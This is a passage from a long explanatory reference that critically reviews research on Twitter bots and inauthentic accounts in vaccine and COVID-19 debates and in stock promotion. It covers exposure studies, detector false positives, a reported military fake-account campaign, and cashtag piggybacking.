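Equal totals can also come from accounts that each take one side. The sophisticated bots, for example, came from lists of accounts with no known common owner, so half could have belonged to people who supported vaccines and half to people who opposed them. Their balanced total is not evidence of any one operator's strategy. The trolls had a single employer, so their balanced total is stronger evidence of a strategy, but they too posted as characters with different opinions.

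Dror Walter and colleagues sorted the Russian accounts by the character each one played. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and The Communication Initiative, a network for health communicators, summarised their results.

| Character | Accounts that mentioned vaccines | Side taken in vaccine tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporter | 17% | 54% anti-vaccine |
| Liberal opponent of Trump | 2% | 52% neutral, 38% pro-vaccine |
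| African American | about 11% | Balanced, slightly more negative than positive |
| Source of soft news | 22% | Mostly neutral |

A user who followed one of the fake Trump supporters would have seen mostly anti-vaccine tweets rather than both sides of the debate. The African American characters were roughly balanced as a group, as were the accounts that posted on mixed international topics, but each account could still have taken one side. The tweets from the fake Trump supporters and liberals fit a plan to make vaccination a partisan issue at least as well as a plan to make the science look unsettled. They are also consistent with staff writing whatever they thought their characters would say. #VaccinateUS is the clearest case in which both sides appeared in one place.

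Vaccines were also a small part of the trolls' work. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation* describes Russian trolls posting about diets, abortion, opioids, prescription drugs and health insurance. The 253 tweets are very few for an organisation whose accounts posted 175,993 in eleven weeks of 2016. Broniatowski doubted that the campaign was well planned. "Sometimes they are just trying stuff," he told Vanian (2018), in *Why a Russian Anti-Vaccine Trolling Operation Failed to Resonate on Twitter*.

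Hardly any real users replied to #VaccinateUS, which Broniatowski called "the anatomy of a failed information campaign". He thought the messages were too far-fetched even for people who believe in conspiracy theories. The messages may have been meant to create a false balance, but very few people saw them.

The trolls' other vaccine tweets may have done better, since they did not depend on an invented hashtag. *Vaccine misinformation types and properties in Russian troll tweets* examined 1,959 of them. The most common misinformation concerned the personal dangers of vaccines (43.0%), followed by violations of civil liberties (20.2%) and conspiracies (18.6%). Broniatowski told Gizmodo that some of the accounts his team had flagged had hundreds of thousands of followers, and that the tweets had made millions of impressions at a low estimate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing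 how many vaccine tweets people saw from other accounts.

### What American users could have seen

Dunn, Surian and colleagues (2020), in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information*, sampled 53,188 active Twitter users in the United States, whether or not they had ever seen or shared anything about vaccines, and recorded which accounts each user followed. They also collected about 21 million vaccine tweets posted between January 2017 and December 2019. They then matched the tweets to the followed accounts to count the vaccine tweets that had probably appeared in each user's feed.

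They then scored the 5,124,906 accounts behind the vaccine tweets with Botometer and labelled the 197,971 that scored above 0.5, just under 4%, as bots.

| Potential exposures per user over almost three years | Median | Middle half of users |
|---|---|---|
| All vaccine tweets | 757 | 168 to 4,435 |
| Vaccine-critical tweets | 27 | 6 to 169 |
| Vaccine tweets from bots | 0 | 0 to 12 |

The median user could have seen about five vaccine tweets a week, and a critical one every five or six weeks. At least half of the users had no vaccine tweets from bots in their feeds, and three-quarters had no more than 12 in three years. Of all users, 36.7% reposted something about vaccines, but only 4.5% reposted something critical of them and 2.1% reposted a bot.

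Half of the panel's 53,188 people could have seen at least 757 vaccine tweets each, which makes over 20 million potential exposures in the panel alone. The millions of impressions for the Russian and spam accounts are small by comparison, because those accounts had all of Twitter as their possible audience over a similar length of time.

A group of accounts can post about vaccines often and still reach few people. Broniatowski and colleagues compared how often the accounts in a group mentioned vaccines with how often ordinary users did. Estimating exposure also requires knowing how many such accounts there were and how many real people followed them. For example, hypothetical bots that post ten times as often as people could still reach few of them if the bots had few followers.

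| | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 1,900 |
| Vaccine tweets per account | 50 | 5 |
| Total vaccine tweets | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Real followers per account | 10 | 300 |
| Potential exposures | 50,000 | 2,850,000 |

The bots made up 5% of the accounts and posted 34% of the tweets, but they supplied less than 2% of potential exposures. Whether they seem to have produced a third of the debate or hardly mattered therefore depends on whether a study counts tweets or exposures, and both counts would be correct. Dunn (2020), in *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?*, makes the same point by comparing a tweet from an account without followers to a major news article. He thinks studies of posts are popular partly because they are easy and partly because they let people blame outsiders.

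The exposure study counted only posts from accounts that people followed, so it missed anything they found through a search, a hashtag page or a reply from a stranger. Hashtag flooding reaches people by those routes. The median of zero also gives little information about the small group with the highest exposure. In the 2016 election, 1% of one survey's respondents received 70% of the Russian trolls' posts.

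The two studies also covered mostly different years, overlapping only from January to September 2017. Twitter had identified over 2,700 of the Internet Research Agency's accounts by the end of that October. Dunn and colleagues therefore measured low exposure mainly in a period when many of the Russian trolls had already gone. Their result is strong evidence about suspected bots between 2017 and 2019, but it cannot show how many people saw the trolls' vaccine tweets in 2015 or 2016.

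### Doctors, farmers and a sick dog

Dunn and colleagues gave Gallwitz and Kreil their list of supposed bots, which few other researchers had been willing to do. A hand check of 121 accounts from that list showed that 116 belonged to people or organisations.

Many of the accounts belonged to people or organisations with obvious reasons to mention vaccines, including paediatricians, a former director at the World Health Organization, a Canadian academy for the history of pharmacy and a public health officer from Kampala. Others were in the data by accident. A farming newspaper in Wisconsin had written about vaccinating animals. At least two accounts had reposted an appeal, also reposted by about 177,000 others, that sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever and contained the word "vaccinations".

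None of the five automated accounts spread criticism of vaccines. They included a feed of links about pit bulls, an account that reposted anything tagged #GreenEnergy, and a hospital doctor's account that used a scheduling service and had gained 11 followers in a year.

Gallwitz and Kreil estimated from the sample that about 190,000 of the supposed bots were human. The labels were therefore very unreliable, though Botometer had not performed especially badly. A false positive rate of only about 3.7% would wrongly flag 190,000 people among some five million, and that rate is lower than the 5% in the worked example at the start of this reference. Bots seem to have been so rare among the accounts discussing vaccines that even a small error rate produced more false positives than correct detections.

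Cresci and colleagues replied that Gallwitz and Kreil had treated suspended accounts as human and had presented clearly automated accounts as errors. The first point could change the estimate only slightly. The second does not change it, because Gallwitz and Kreil reported the five automated accounts separately and left them out of the 190,000. Cresci and colleagues are right that these five count as bots under the broad definition, but that means about 4% of the labels that could be checked were correct.

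The criticism mostly strengthens Dunn and colleagues' conclusion. If most of the "bots" were people, exposure to actual bots was even lower than they reported. But the error weakens any claims in the study about how bots behaved, because most users who had reposted a "bot" had probably reposted a doctor, someone worried about a dog, or a newspaper.

Bots that Botometer missed would instead make the estimate of exposure too low. In tests by Gallwitz and Kreil, Botometer classified 60.7% of one collection of openly automated accounts as human. If it missed the same share of the vaccine bots, and the missed bots reached people as often as the others, real exposure to bots would be about two and a half times the exposure from correctly flagged accounts. That would still be a small part of the vaccine tweets in most people's feeds.

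### Bots that supported vaccines

Xiaoyi Yuan and colleagues studied 669,136 tweets from February and early March 2015, just after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California. In a 2021 review of 18 studies, *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, Wawrzuta, Jaworski and colleagues report that 77% of the bots in Yuan's study favoured vaccination. The bots mainly reposted tweets from accounts on their own side.

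Bots that repost their own side add to the volume of agreement but seldom reach people who disagree. This was as true of the anti-vaccine minority as of the majority, so neither group was well placed to persuade the other. The 77% does not necessarily indicate an organised pro-vaccine botnet. Health bodies and news organisations were urging people to get vaccinated in those weeks, and many of them schedule their posts. People wrongly labelled as bots would also have repeated the most common human opinion.

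The result looks like the reverse of what Broniatowski and colleagues found for content polluters, but they studied known spammers over three years, while this sample consisted of accounts that seemed automated during five weeks of an outbreak. Together, the two results are a good reason not to treat "vaccine bots" as one group with one opinion.

The committed opponents of vaccines were mostly people. In Dunn and colleagues' panel, critical tweets made up most of the vaccine material in the feeds of 5.8% of users, or about 3,100 people. These users were more likely than others to repost vaccine tweets, especially critical ones. Only a small part of the critical material came from bots, so deleting every bot would probably have changed their feeds little.

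In 2015 Dunn's team found that a user's first tweet about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, was more likely to be critical if the user already followed critics of the vaccine. In 2017 they found lower uptake of the vaccine in parts of the United States where Twitter users had more exposure to certain negative topics. Both findings are correlations. Parents who already distrust vaccines may choose to follow others who do, and a place with many such parents will have both lower uptake and more critical tweets.

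## COVID-19 on Twitter, 2020 and 2021

Lockdowns moved much of public life online in early 2020, and huge numbers of Twitter users argued about the new coronavirus. Within weeks, researchers who had looked for bots in elections and earlier vaccine debates began looking for them in this debate. A cautious paper by Emilio Ferrara and a much less cautious claim from Carnegie Mellon University attracted particular attention that spring.

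### Ferrara's comparison of high and low bot scores

Ferrara (2020), in *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies Are Populated by Twitter Bots?*, examined 43.3 million English tweets about the virus from 21 January to 12 March 2020. In his earlier work with Bessi on the 2016 election, he had counted every account with a bot score above 0.5 as a bot, but here he ranked the accounts by their Botometer scores and compared only the top tenth with the bottom tenth. He did not label any single account a bot or estimate how many bots there were.

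The method is more cautious because a detector is least reliable for accounts with middling scores. Errors also distort a comparison less than a count. If some accounts in the top tenth are really people, and the errors are random, the study will understate the difference between the two groups. Errors that are not random can still create a false difference, for example if the detector tends to give new accounts high scores.

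Ranking accounts by bot score does not guarantee that the top tenth are bots, since any collection of accounts has a top tenth, even one without bots. Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher who builds bots himself, praised the paper's openness (Kazemi 2020, *@tinysubversions Twitter archive*), but he mistakenly thought that the top group had bot scores of 90% or more. The lower half of that group averaged 0.59 and the upper half 0.79.

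Ferrara's best-known figure compares the top and bottom 5%. The table gives averages for each group, except in the last two rows, which give percentages of accounts.

| | Lowest-scoring 5% | Highest-scoring 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bot score | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Tweets since the account opened | 15,312 | 1,627 |
| Share of those tweets about COVID-19 | 0.03% | 0.81% |
| Suspended by Twitter | 2.34% | 2.24% |
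| Verified by Twitter | 1.9% | 0.06% |

The highest-scoring accounts devoted 27 times as large a share of their tweets to COVID-19 as the lowest-scoring accounts did. Ferrara writes that they posted 27 times more about it, but they were younger accounts that had posted about a tenth as much overall, so a few tweets about the virus made up a much larger share. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 13 tweets about COVID-19 for each high-scoring account and 5 for each low-scoring one. In total, the top tenth of accounts by score posted fewer English tweets about the virus than the bottom tenth, 671,774 against 756,940. Reposts made up 80% of the high-scoring accounts' tweets and 62% of the low-scoring accounts' tweets.

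Ferrara listed the ten most common hashtags and three-word phrases in each group and kept those that appeared on only one group's list. The low-scoring accounts mostly used terms about public health and the news. The high-scoring accounts also used news terms, along with slogans of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret plot against Donald Trump, and references to Infowars, a conspiracy website. Ferrara found that hundreds of their popular tweets followed a template, with a headline about the virus, a string of political hashtags and a link, often to YouTube. Typical headlines claimed that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory or was a "globalist biological weapon".

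The templates are good evidence that somebody automated some of the conspiracy posting. The evidence for a single campaign is weaker. Ferrara suspected coordination because the political hashtags all peaked in the second and third weeks of February. But the hashtags would also peak together if unconnected people posted tweets that each carried several of them.

Ferrara's checks also give weaker support for the bot scores than he suggests. Among accounts that used the groups' typical phrases, Twitter had verified 9 of 1,803 high-scoring accounts and 215 of 1,037 low-scoring ones. He gives the first figure as 0.05% and concludes that low-scoring accounts were 414 times more likely to be verified. The correct percentage is 0.5%, so the ratio is about 41. Verification is a poor test anyway, because Botometer's makers had used verified celebrities as examples of humans. Ferrara also reports a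 strong correlation between bot scores and suspensions, but Twitter had suspended the top and bottom 5% of accounts by bot score at almost the same rate. It had suspended accounts between the 60th and 80th percentiles most often, at about 3.4%.

Ferrara could not tell who ran the high-scoring accounts. Their tweets passed through the Twitter data centre serving Asia, Russia and the Middle East more often than those of the low-scoring accounts, and he speculated that some came from state operations. But Botometer is less reliable in languages other than English, so people in those regions may have received higher scores for that reason. He did not measure how many people saw the tweets, though the high-scoring accounts had only about a tenth as many followers as the low-scoring ones.

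### The claim about "reopening America"

Kathleen Carley's team at Carnegie Mellon collected more than 200 million tweets about the coronavirus from January 2020 onwards. In a seminar on 31 March, Carley said that about 45% of users in the discussion were "more than 50% likely to be bots", according to the blog post *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020). Her group used its own detector, BotHunter, which, like Botometer, is a random forest trained on labelled accounts. The "Reopen America" protests against lockdown began only in April, so the 45% figure cannot originally have referred to them.

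Carnegie Mellon University publicised the work in May with a news release, *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots*. It does not mention 45% or "nearly half". It says that 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000 were bots, and that bots were dominating conversations about reopening America. It also says that accounts that were possibly "humans with bot assistants" posted 66% of the tweets and definite bots posted 34%. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no tweets from unassisted people, so they presumably cover only tweets from suspected bots, but the release does not explain this.

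News stories repeated the "nearly half" figure but differed on what it measured. Michigan Public's *Researchers* (2020), an NPR story, gave it as a share of accounts in the headline and as a share of tweets further down. The text of MIT Technology Review's *Nearly half of Twitter accounts pushing to reopen America may be bots* (2020) put bots at 45% to 60% of accounts discussing COVID-19 in general, compared with a usual 10% to 20%, but the headline applied the figure to accounts calling for reopening. CNN's *Twitter accounts discussing ‘reopening America’ may be bots, research finds* also applied it to the reopening discussion.

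Other headlines reported a finding about accounts as a finding about tweets, among them CBS News' *Twitter Bots May Be Responsible For Half Of Reopening America Tweets* and The Independent's *Covid-19 conspiracy bots could be responsible for half of all virus tweets*. ITPro changed "half" to "most" in *Researchers attribute most 'reopen America' tweets to bots*. According to Mehrotra (2020), in *We Can’t Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots*, about a dozen outlets published the finding based on a press release, and Twitter users, including Hillary Clinton, who had 27.9 million followers, shared their articles hundreds of thousands of times.

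*Who's a Bot?* (Roberts, 2020), a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, reported the objections. Kazemi had looked for a paper, data or code behind the claim and found none. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, wrote that the company had seen no evidence for the claim. Roth could see data that outsiders could not, but Twitter had an interest in playing down bots. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that "disinformation about disinformation is still disinformation". Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued that researchers should measure the tweets people see, since bots can post any number of tweets that nobody reads.

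Carley told Roberts that another group had once taken her team's data and published first, so she would not release the data until a journal accepted the paper. She also worried about breaking Twitter's terms of service. She had shared preliminary results because journalists and colleagues asked for them, and thought she was "doing a service". Her reasons are understandable, but without a list of accounts nobody else could check the number while it was in the news.

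Kazemi also inspected accounts that other researchers had labelled as bots to train Botometer. He found people who used social media in what he called "uncool or gauche" ways, such as constantly sharing news articles. Many people he asked thought that a long number in a username was a sign of a bot, but Twitter had assigned such names to new users since at least 2017, and many never changed them. Some real bots were harmless, including the accounts of health clinics that used marketing software to remind people to wash their hands.

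Carley agreed that bots are not necessarily malicious. In June, news reports cited Carnegie Mellon research suggesting that bots made up 30% to 49% of the accounts tweeting about the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Carley told Roberts that 90.6% of the tweets she had collected about Black Lives Matter supported the movement and that the bots' tweets hardly affected that proportion. Many of those bots were reposting news or messages from health agencies.

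In May, however, Carley had said that the accounts looked like "a propaganda machine" and matched Russian and Chinese methods, but admitted that proving it would take enormous resources. The evidence that some accounts worked together is better. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) analysed tweets from April to June 2020 containing words such as "reopen" and "liberate", and detected three coordinated campaigns. The search also picked up tweets on unrelated subjects, and some of the coordination concerned those. Since people can coordinate without software, these campaigns do not confirm the bot count.

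### Bots in the vaccine rollout

Vaccination began in December 2020, and several research groups looked for bots in the arguments that followed. Ruiz-Núñez, Segado-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Bots’ Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks*, collected Spanish-language tweets containing the slogans "yo me vacuno" (I'm getting vaccinated) and "yo no me vacuno" (I'm not). Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter*, used English tweets with hashtags for four vaccines.

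For *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2023) collected 294 million English tweets over 2021 to find out who spread links to unreliable websites. *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout*, by Carley and two colleagues, compared supporters and opponents of vaccination in three short periods between 1 December and 31 January.

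| Study | How researchers identified bots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues | Botometer, 0.76 or above | Abstract: 14.31% of users on the pro-vaccine side, 16.19% on the other; results section: 6.27% and 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Botometer, above 0.5 | 8.87% of users, 11% of tweets |
| *Social-Cyber Maneuvers* | BotHunter, 75% or above | A higher share of bots among opponents than supporters in all three periods |
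| Pierri and colleagues | Average BotometerLite score, no threshold | 0.22 for all vaccine tweets, 0.25 for tweets linking to unreliable sites |

The Spanish study gives two sets of percentages without explaining the difference. Its results section counts 162 bots on the pro-vaccine side, after excluding 240 accounts that Botometer could not check. Together these make 402, two fewer than the number of bots in the abstract. Adding the unchecked accounts to the bots on the anti-vaccine side gives 15.8%, close to the abstract's 16.19%. The abstract may therefore count every unchecked account as a bot. The lower figures in the results section are safer to use.

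Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues conclude that only the pro-vaccine bots had a significant influence, and only on interactions (likes and reposts), not on impressions, which they estimated by multiplying tweets by followers. Pro-vaccine bots received an average of 125 interactions each and anti-vaccine bots 24. The average across all users was 368 on the pro-vaccine side and 23 on the other, so pro-vaccine tweets drew more interactions whoever posted them. The pro-vaccine bots were 6.27% of users but received only 4.3% of the interactions, so their influence is hard to call unusual. About half of their messages were political, and 7% supported the anti-vaccine movement.

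Zhang and colleagues found that bots' English tweets were more optimistic than people's. In spring 2021, people worried about reports of blood clots, while bots' tweets emphasised that the clots were rare. That summer, bots posted that vaccines worked against the Delta variant. The researchers drew this contrast from tweets that contained the most common words, and many of their examples from bots are news headlines. An automated news feed that repeats official announcements will sound optimistic even if nobody intends to persuade. The researchers say they cannot infer the operators' intentions. They also deleted repeated tweets before counting, which probably removed much of the amplification that bots specialise in.

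Carley and her colleagues found proportionally more bots among vaccine opponents than among supporters. This is consistent with the finding that most bots favoured vaccines, because supporters were much more numerous. In the first week of December, they classed 216,156 users as supporters and 36,609 as opponents. If 5% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents had been bots, for example, there would have been about 10,800 pro-vaccine bots and 3,700 anti-vaccine bots.

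They also ranked the most influential accounts on each side. At their peak, bots made up 16 of the 100 most shared anti-vaccine accounts and 24 of the 100 that most often exchanged mentions or reposts. The researchers took these exchanges as a sign that people were engaging with bots, but bots that repost each other would also rank highly. By late January, only 4 of the 100 most shared anti-vaccine accounts were bots.

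The researchers attribute this drop to Twitter's decision in mid-December to remove false claims about the vaccines. Twitter also removed many accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, so the vaccine policy may not have been the only cause. The method for assigning users to a side was also less reliable in that last period, when its average confidence for opponents fell from 85% to 67%.

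Pierri and colleagues found that tweets linking to unreliable sites came from accounts with slightly higher bot scores than the accounts behind vaccine tweets in general. The difference of 0.03 is statistically significant, but even tiny differences can be with so many tweets, and it gives no reason to think that bots drove the sharing. Bot scores showed no notable trend over the year, while links to unreliable sites became more common.

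Verified accounts mattered much more than bots. About 800 of them received roughly a third of all reposts of links to unreliable sites on an average day. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founder of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, received 13.4% of the year's total. Pierri and colleagues found that 1.5% of vaccine tweets linked to unreliable sites and 7.8% to mainstream news. They measured sharing rather than exposure, so they could not tell whether the links reached a wide audience or circulated within a small group.

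### The US military's accounts in the Philippines

None of these studies identified an operator, but Reuters did in June 2024. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* reported that the US military had used fake accounts to disparage the Chinese vaccine Sinovac, along with Chinese masks and test kits, among people in the Philippines. The campaign began in spring 2020, spread beyond Southeast Asia, and ended in mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. Most were created in the summer of 2020 and used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus".

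X removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them, and concluded from their activity and its internal data that they were a coordinated bot campaign. X did not publish that data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the posting was automated. Former officials described fake personas run by the military and its contractors, which people could also have operated by hand. The safest description is therefore coordinated inauthentic behaviour that probably involved some automation. The attribution to the military is much firmer, because it rests on insiders' testimony and a senior defence official confirmed the campaign to Reuters. Reuters did not measure how many Filipinos saw the posts or refused a vaccine because of them.

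### Health debates after 2021

There is little evidence about bots in more recent health debates. The most relevant recent study, *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots* (2026), concerns cancer misinformation. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, which has made it much harder to repeat the COVID-19 studies on newer subjects, such as the American measles outbreaks of 2025. Without such studies, researchers cannot reliably estimate what share of the measles debate came from bots.

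## Stock and cryptocurrency promotion

The effects of bots should be easier to measure in financial markets than in elections or vaccine debates, because prices are public and change by the second. Researchers studying elections or vaccine debates have to rely on surveys, or on guesses from people's later tweets. Bot operators also have an obvious financial motive to target markets. In a pump-and-dump scheme, people who own a cheap share or coin spread false or misleading claims to raise its price, then sell to the buyers they have attracted.

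### How a false post can move a price

Some investors run programs that scan social media for news, or measure how often and how favourably people mention a company, and trade on the results. These programs can react within seconds, before anyone has checked whether a post is true.

The usual example is the hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account on 23 April 2013. The intruders posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost $200 billion in value within two minutes, according to *We're in a digital world filled with lots of social bots* (Good, 2016). *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) puts the loss at $136 billion. Prices recovered within minutes. Good adds that people only presume that trading programs responded to the tweet, and human traders could also have sold when they saw it.

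A single tweet from the Associated Press account, which was not a bot, was enough to move the market because traders trusted the news agency. Unknown accounts lack that reputation and need another way to get noticed, such as posting the same message in large numbers.

The share prices of small companies are easier to move, with or without trading programs. A company's market value is the latest price paid for a share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the ones nobody is selling. If few shares are traded, a few buyers can multiply the company's market value.

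### Cynk Technology in 2014

Cynk Technology had one employee, no revenue, no assets and an office address in Belize. Its shares rarely traded. On 17 June 2014, 367,000 shares changed hands and the price rose from 18 cents to $4.25, according to BuzzFeed News. By 9 July it had reached $14.71. Business Insider's *A 'Social Networking' Stock Has Exploded 25,000% In A Few Days* reported that just under 100,000 of the company's 291 million shares had traded that day. Those shares were worth less than $1.5 million at the closing price, which valued Cynk at $4.3 billion.

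The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended trading on 11 July, a day after the price passed $21. The price collapsed when trading resumed and closed at 60 cents on 28 July. The SEC (2015) alleged that Phillip Kueber secretly controlled most of the shares through relatives, associates and offshore companies, and that the suspension came before he could sell. He pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, forfeited $1.2 million and received three years of supervised release, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment in Microcap Fraud Case* (2018).

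The U.S. Department of Justice's *Architect Of Offshore Fraud Haven* describes a wiretapped call on 15 May 2014 in which Gregg Mulholland, who ran an offshore brokerage, told his trader that he owned "all the free trading" shares of Cynk. Nobody had traded the stock in the 24 trading days before the call. Mulholland pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy that involved manipulating the shares of more than 40 companies, and a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

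The fraud is well established, but the bots' role in it is not. BuzzFeed News saw a "barrage" of Twitter accounts posting near-identical messages about how fast Cynk was rising. Good compared these accounts to a coordinated network. Cresci and colleagues went further and wrote that automatic trading programs had detected the fake discussion and invested heavily. According to *Tainted Tweets*, an article in the magazine of USC's Viterbi engineering school, regulators eventually traced the surge to social bots.

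The announcements by the SEC and the Department of Justice describe hidden ownership, false filings and manipulated trading, but do not mention bots. Near-identical tweets are a reasonable sign of coordination, but one person with several accounts could have posted them by hand, and penny-stock traders often copy each other's alerts. The tweets also reported a rise that had already begun, so they may not have caused the first jump in price. Heavy buying by trading programs seems unlikely on a day when fewer than 100,000 shares traded. The Cynk case strongly suggests that inflating a small company's share price takes little money, but it is poor evidence that bots can do it.

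### Famous cashtags next to obscure ones

The largest study of bots that promoted shares covered May to September 2017. Cresci and colleagues collected about 9 million tweets that contained the cashtag of at least one of 6,689 stocks on the main American markets, such as Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange. A cashtag is a dollar sign and a ticker symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple, that users can click on or search for like a hashtag.

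Many of the tweets also contained other cashtags, so the collection covered 30,032 companies. About three-quarters of these (22,956) traded only over the counter, in a market with much looser requirements than the main exchanges. The median over-the-counter company was worth about $31 million, compared with $1.8 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. Reposts made up 76% of the tweets that mentioned over-the-counter companies and 21% of those that mentioned New York Stock Exchange companies.

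To find suspicious activity, the researchers counted the hourly tweets about each of the 6,689 listed stocks. They called an hour a peak if its count exceeded the stock's average by more than ten standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much the hourly count usually varies.) For example, a stock that averages 5 tweets an hour with a standard deviation of 4 has a peak only when an hour has more than 45 tweets.

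The rule picked out 1,926 peaks from about 24.6 million stock-hours, or one in every 12,800. There may have been fewer than 1,926 separate events, because a burst of tweets that each named several listed companies could produce a peak for all of them. A takeover bid or a bad earnings report would also produce a peak, so a peak is not evidence of manipulation.

On average, 60% of the tweets in a peak were reposts, compared with 23% across the whole collection. Tweets in peaks also contained many more cashtags than usual, typically a few for famous companies and the rest for obscure ones, with no explanation of what connected them. Cresci and colleagues named this practice cashtag piggybacking because the obscure stocks ride on the popularity of the famous ones.

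Suppose a post reads "$AAPL $AMZN $TSLA $ZZQX all moving today", and ZZQX is a tiny company that nobody discusses. Someone who searches for $AAPL to read about Apple can come across ZZQX, listed as though it belonged with three of the world's largest companies. If 199 bots repost the message within an hour, it also looks popular, which may help it rank higher in the search results.

| Made-up figures | Usual hour | Hour of the reposts |
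|---|---|---|
| Tweets mentioning $AAPL | 400 | 600 |
| Tweets mentioning $ZZQX | 0 | 200 |

A trading program that compares each stock with its own past would see a moderately busy hour for Apple and a sensation at ZZQX.

### Two innocent explanations

People can have good reasons to mention several companies in one tweet. For example, they may list steelmakers affected by a new tariff. The researchers therefore checked whether the companies in each peak tweet were in the same line of business. They used a commercial classification with five levels, from 10 broad economic sectors to 837 narrow activities.

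A tweet's entropy measures how mixed its companies are by industry. A tweet naming four companies scores 0 if they are all in one industry, 0.5 if they are split evenly between two, and 1 if each is in a different industry. At all five levels, the median score of the peak tweets was above 0.5, and their average score was higher than that of the whole collection. Most of the companies were therefore unrelated, although a minority of peak tweets listed companies from a single industry.

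The other possible explanation was that people were listing companies of similar market value. Cresci and colleagues compared the spread of market values among the companies in each peak tweet with the spread in random groups of companies, using 10,000 groups for each size from 2 to 22. Market values varied more within the tweets than within the random groups.

That comparison may be less convincing than it sounds. If every company was equally likely to be drawn, most random groups would have consisted of tiny over-the-counter firms. Any tweet that mentioned Apple would then have had an unusually wide spread of company sizes, and people mention Apple often.

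A comparison of peak tweets with all tweets avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. Over-the-counter stocks appeared next to large companies more often in peaks than elsewhere. In the whole collection, larger companies generally received more tweets, with a rank correlation of 0.63 on the New York Stock Exchange and 0.08 in the over-the-counter market. Within peaks, the over-the-counter correlation was -0.27, so smaller companies tended to appear more often. News rarely produces this pattern, but promoters looking for stocks whose prices are easy to move would.

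The checks do not rule out one ordinary explanation. Many websites and automated accounts publish lists of the stocks that rose most that day, and these lists mix companies of different industries and sizes because they select only by price movement. Mass reposting of such lists would be odd, but the lists need not come from a fraudster.

### Who posted the peak tweets

The researchers looked for bots only in the 100 largest peaks because their method needed a lot of computing power. The method turns each account's history into a string of letters, with different letters for tweets, replies and reposts, and looks for groups of accounts whose strings are suspiciously alike. Of the 25,957 accounts that had posted or reposted a tweet in those peaks, it classified 18,509 (71%) as bots. The researchers also checked some of these accounts by hand and found similar names, joining dates and profile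 pictures.

The 71% applies only to the users who posted the largest bursts, about 1% of the 2.5 million users in the collection, and not to everyone who tweets about shares. A method that looks for similar histories can also mistake people who do little except repost for bots, because their histories are similar too.

Twitter's own decisions provide a check. Between November 2017 and May 2018 the company suspended 9,490 of the accounts, or 37%.

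| | Suspended | Not suspended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as bots | 8,887 | 9,622 | 18,509 |
| Not classified as bots | 603 | 6,845 | 7,448 |
| Total | 9,490 | 16,467 | 25,957 |

Twitter suspended 48% of the accounts that the method had classified as bots and 8% of the others. Twitter also suspends people for spam, so the suspensions do not confirm every label. But they are much stronger evidence than most of the election and vaccine studies had for their labels, and together with the shared names and pictures, they make a botnet very likely.

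Cresci and colleagues did not test whether any price moved, leaving that to later research, and they gave only a "likely" purpose for the tweets. They did not identify the operators or find out whether they owned the shares. Someone selling a subscription to stock tips might have run the same campaign.

### Whether bot tweets move share prices

Rui Fan, Oleksandr Talavera and Vu Tran tried to measure any effect of social bots on the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Between August 2015 and July 2018, they collected 69.8 million tweets containing the companies' names, and kept the 55 companies that averaged at least 100 tweets a day.

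Fan, Talavera and Tran (2019), in *Social media bots and stock markets*, identified bots using nearly the same rules as the study of the Brexit referendum that Talavera co-wrote. They flagged accounts that posted very often, at night or repetitively, and counted an account as a bot if it was flagged on more than half of its active days. By this count, bots posted about 97 of the 1,852 tweets that mentioned an average company each day. The paper's results were similar with stricter rules and with Botometer.

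They then used a regression to test whether a company's tweets were related to its share price, volatility and trading volume. The model controlled for overall market movement, the previous day's return and the number of articles about the company in the *Financial Times*.

Share prices rose very slightly on days when the bots' tweets were more positive. Fan and colleagues measured mood as the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative tweets, and the coefficient for bots was 0.0165. If the ratio doubled, the model would predict a rise of about 0.011%, or 11p on shares worth £1,000. The researchers call this economically meaningful because the average daily return was only 0.0166%, but the gain would not cover the transaction cost of buying the shares.

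Trading volume was more clearly linked to bots. A 1% increase in bot tweets was associated with 0.03% to 0.04% more trading, and the figure was higher on days when people were also tweeting a lot. Fan and colleagues suggest that a few hundred bot tweets at the right moment could therefore raise trading by several per cent, but this holds only if the tweets cause the trading.

They also examined days when tweets about a company suddenly surged. When negative tweets of all kinds surged, the share price fell by 0.38% that day and recovered over the following week. This suggests that some investors overreacted to the tweets or to whatever had prompted them. A surge in bot tweets had no significant relationship with the price on the same day, but prices fell in the week after a surge in positive bot tweets.

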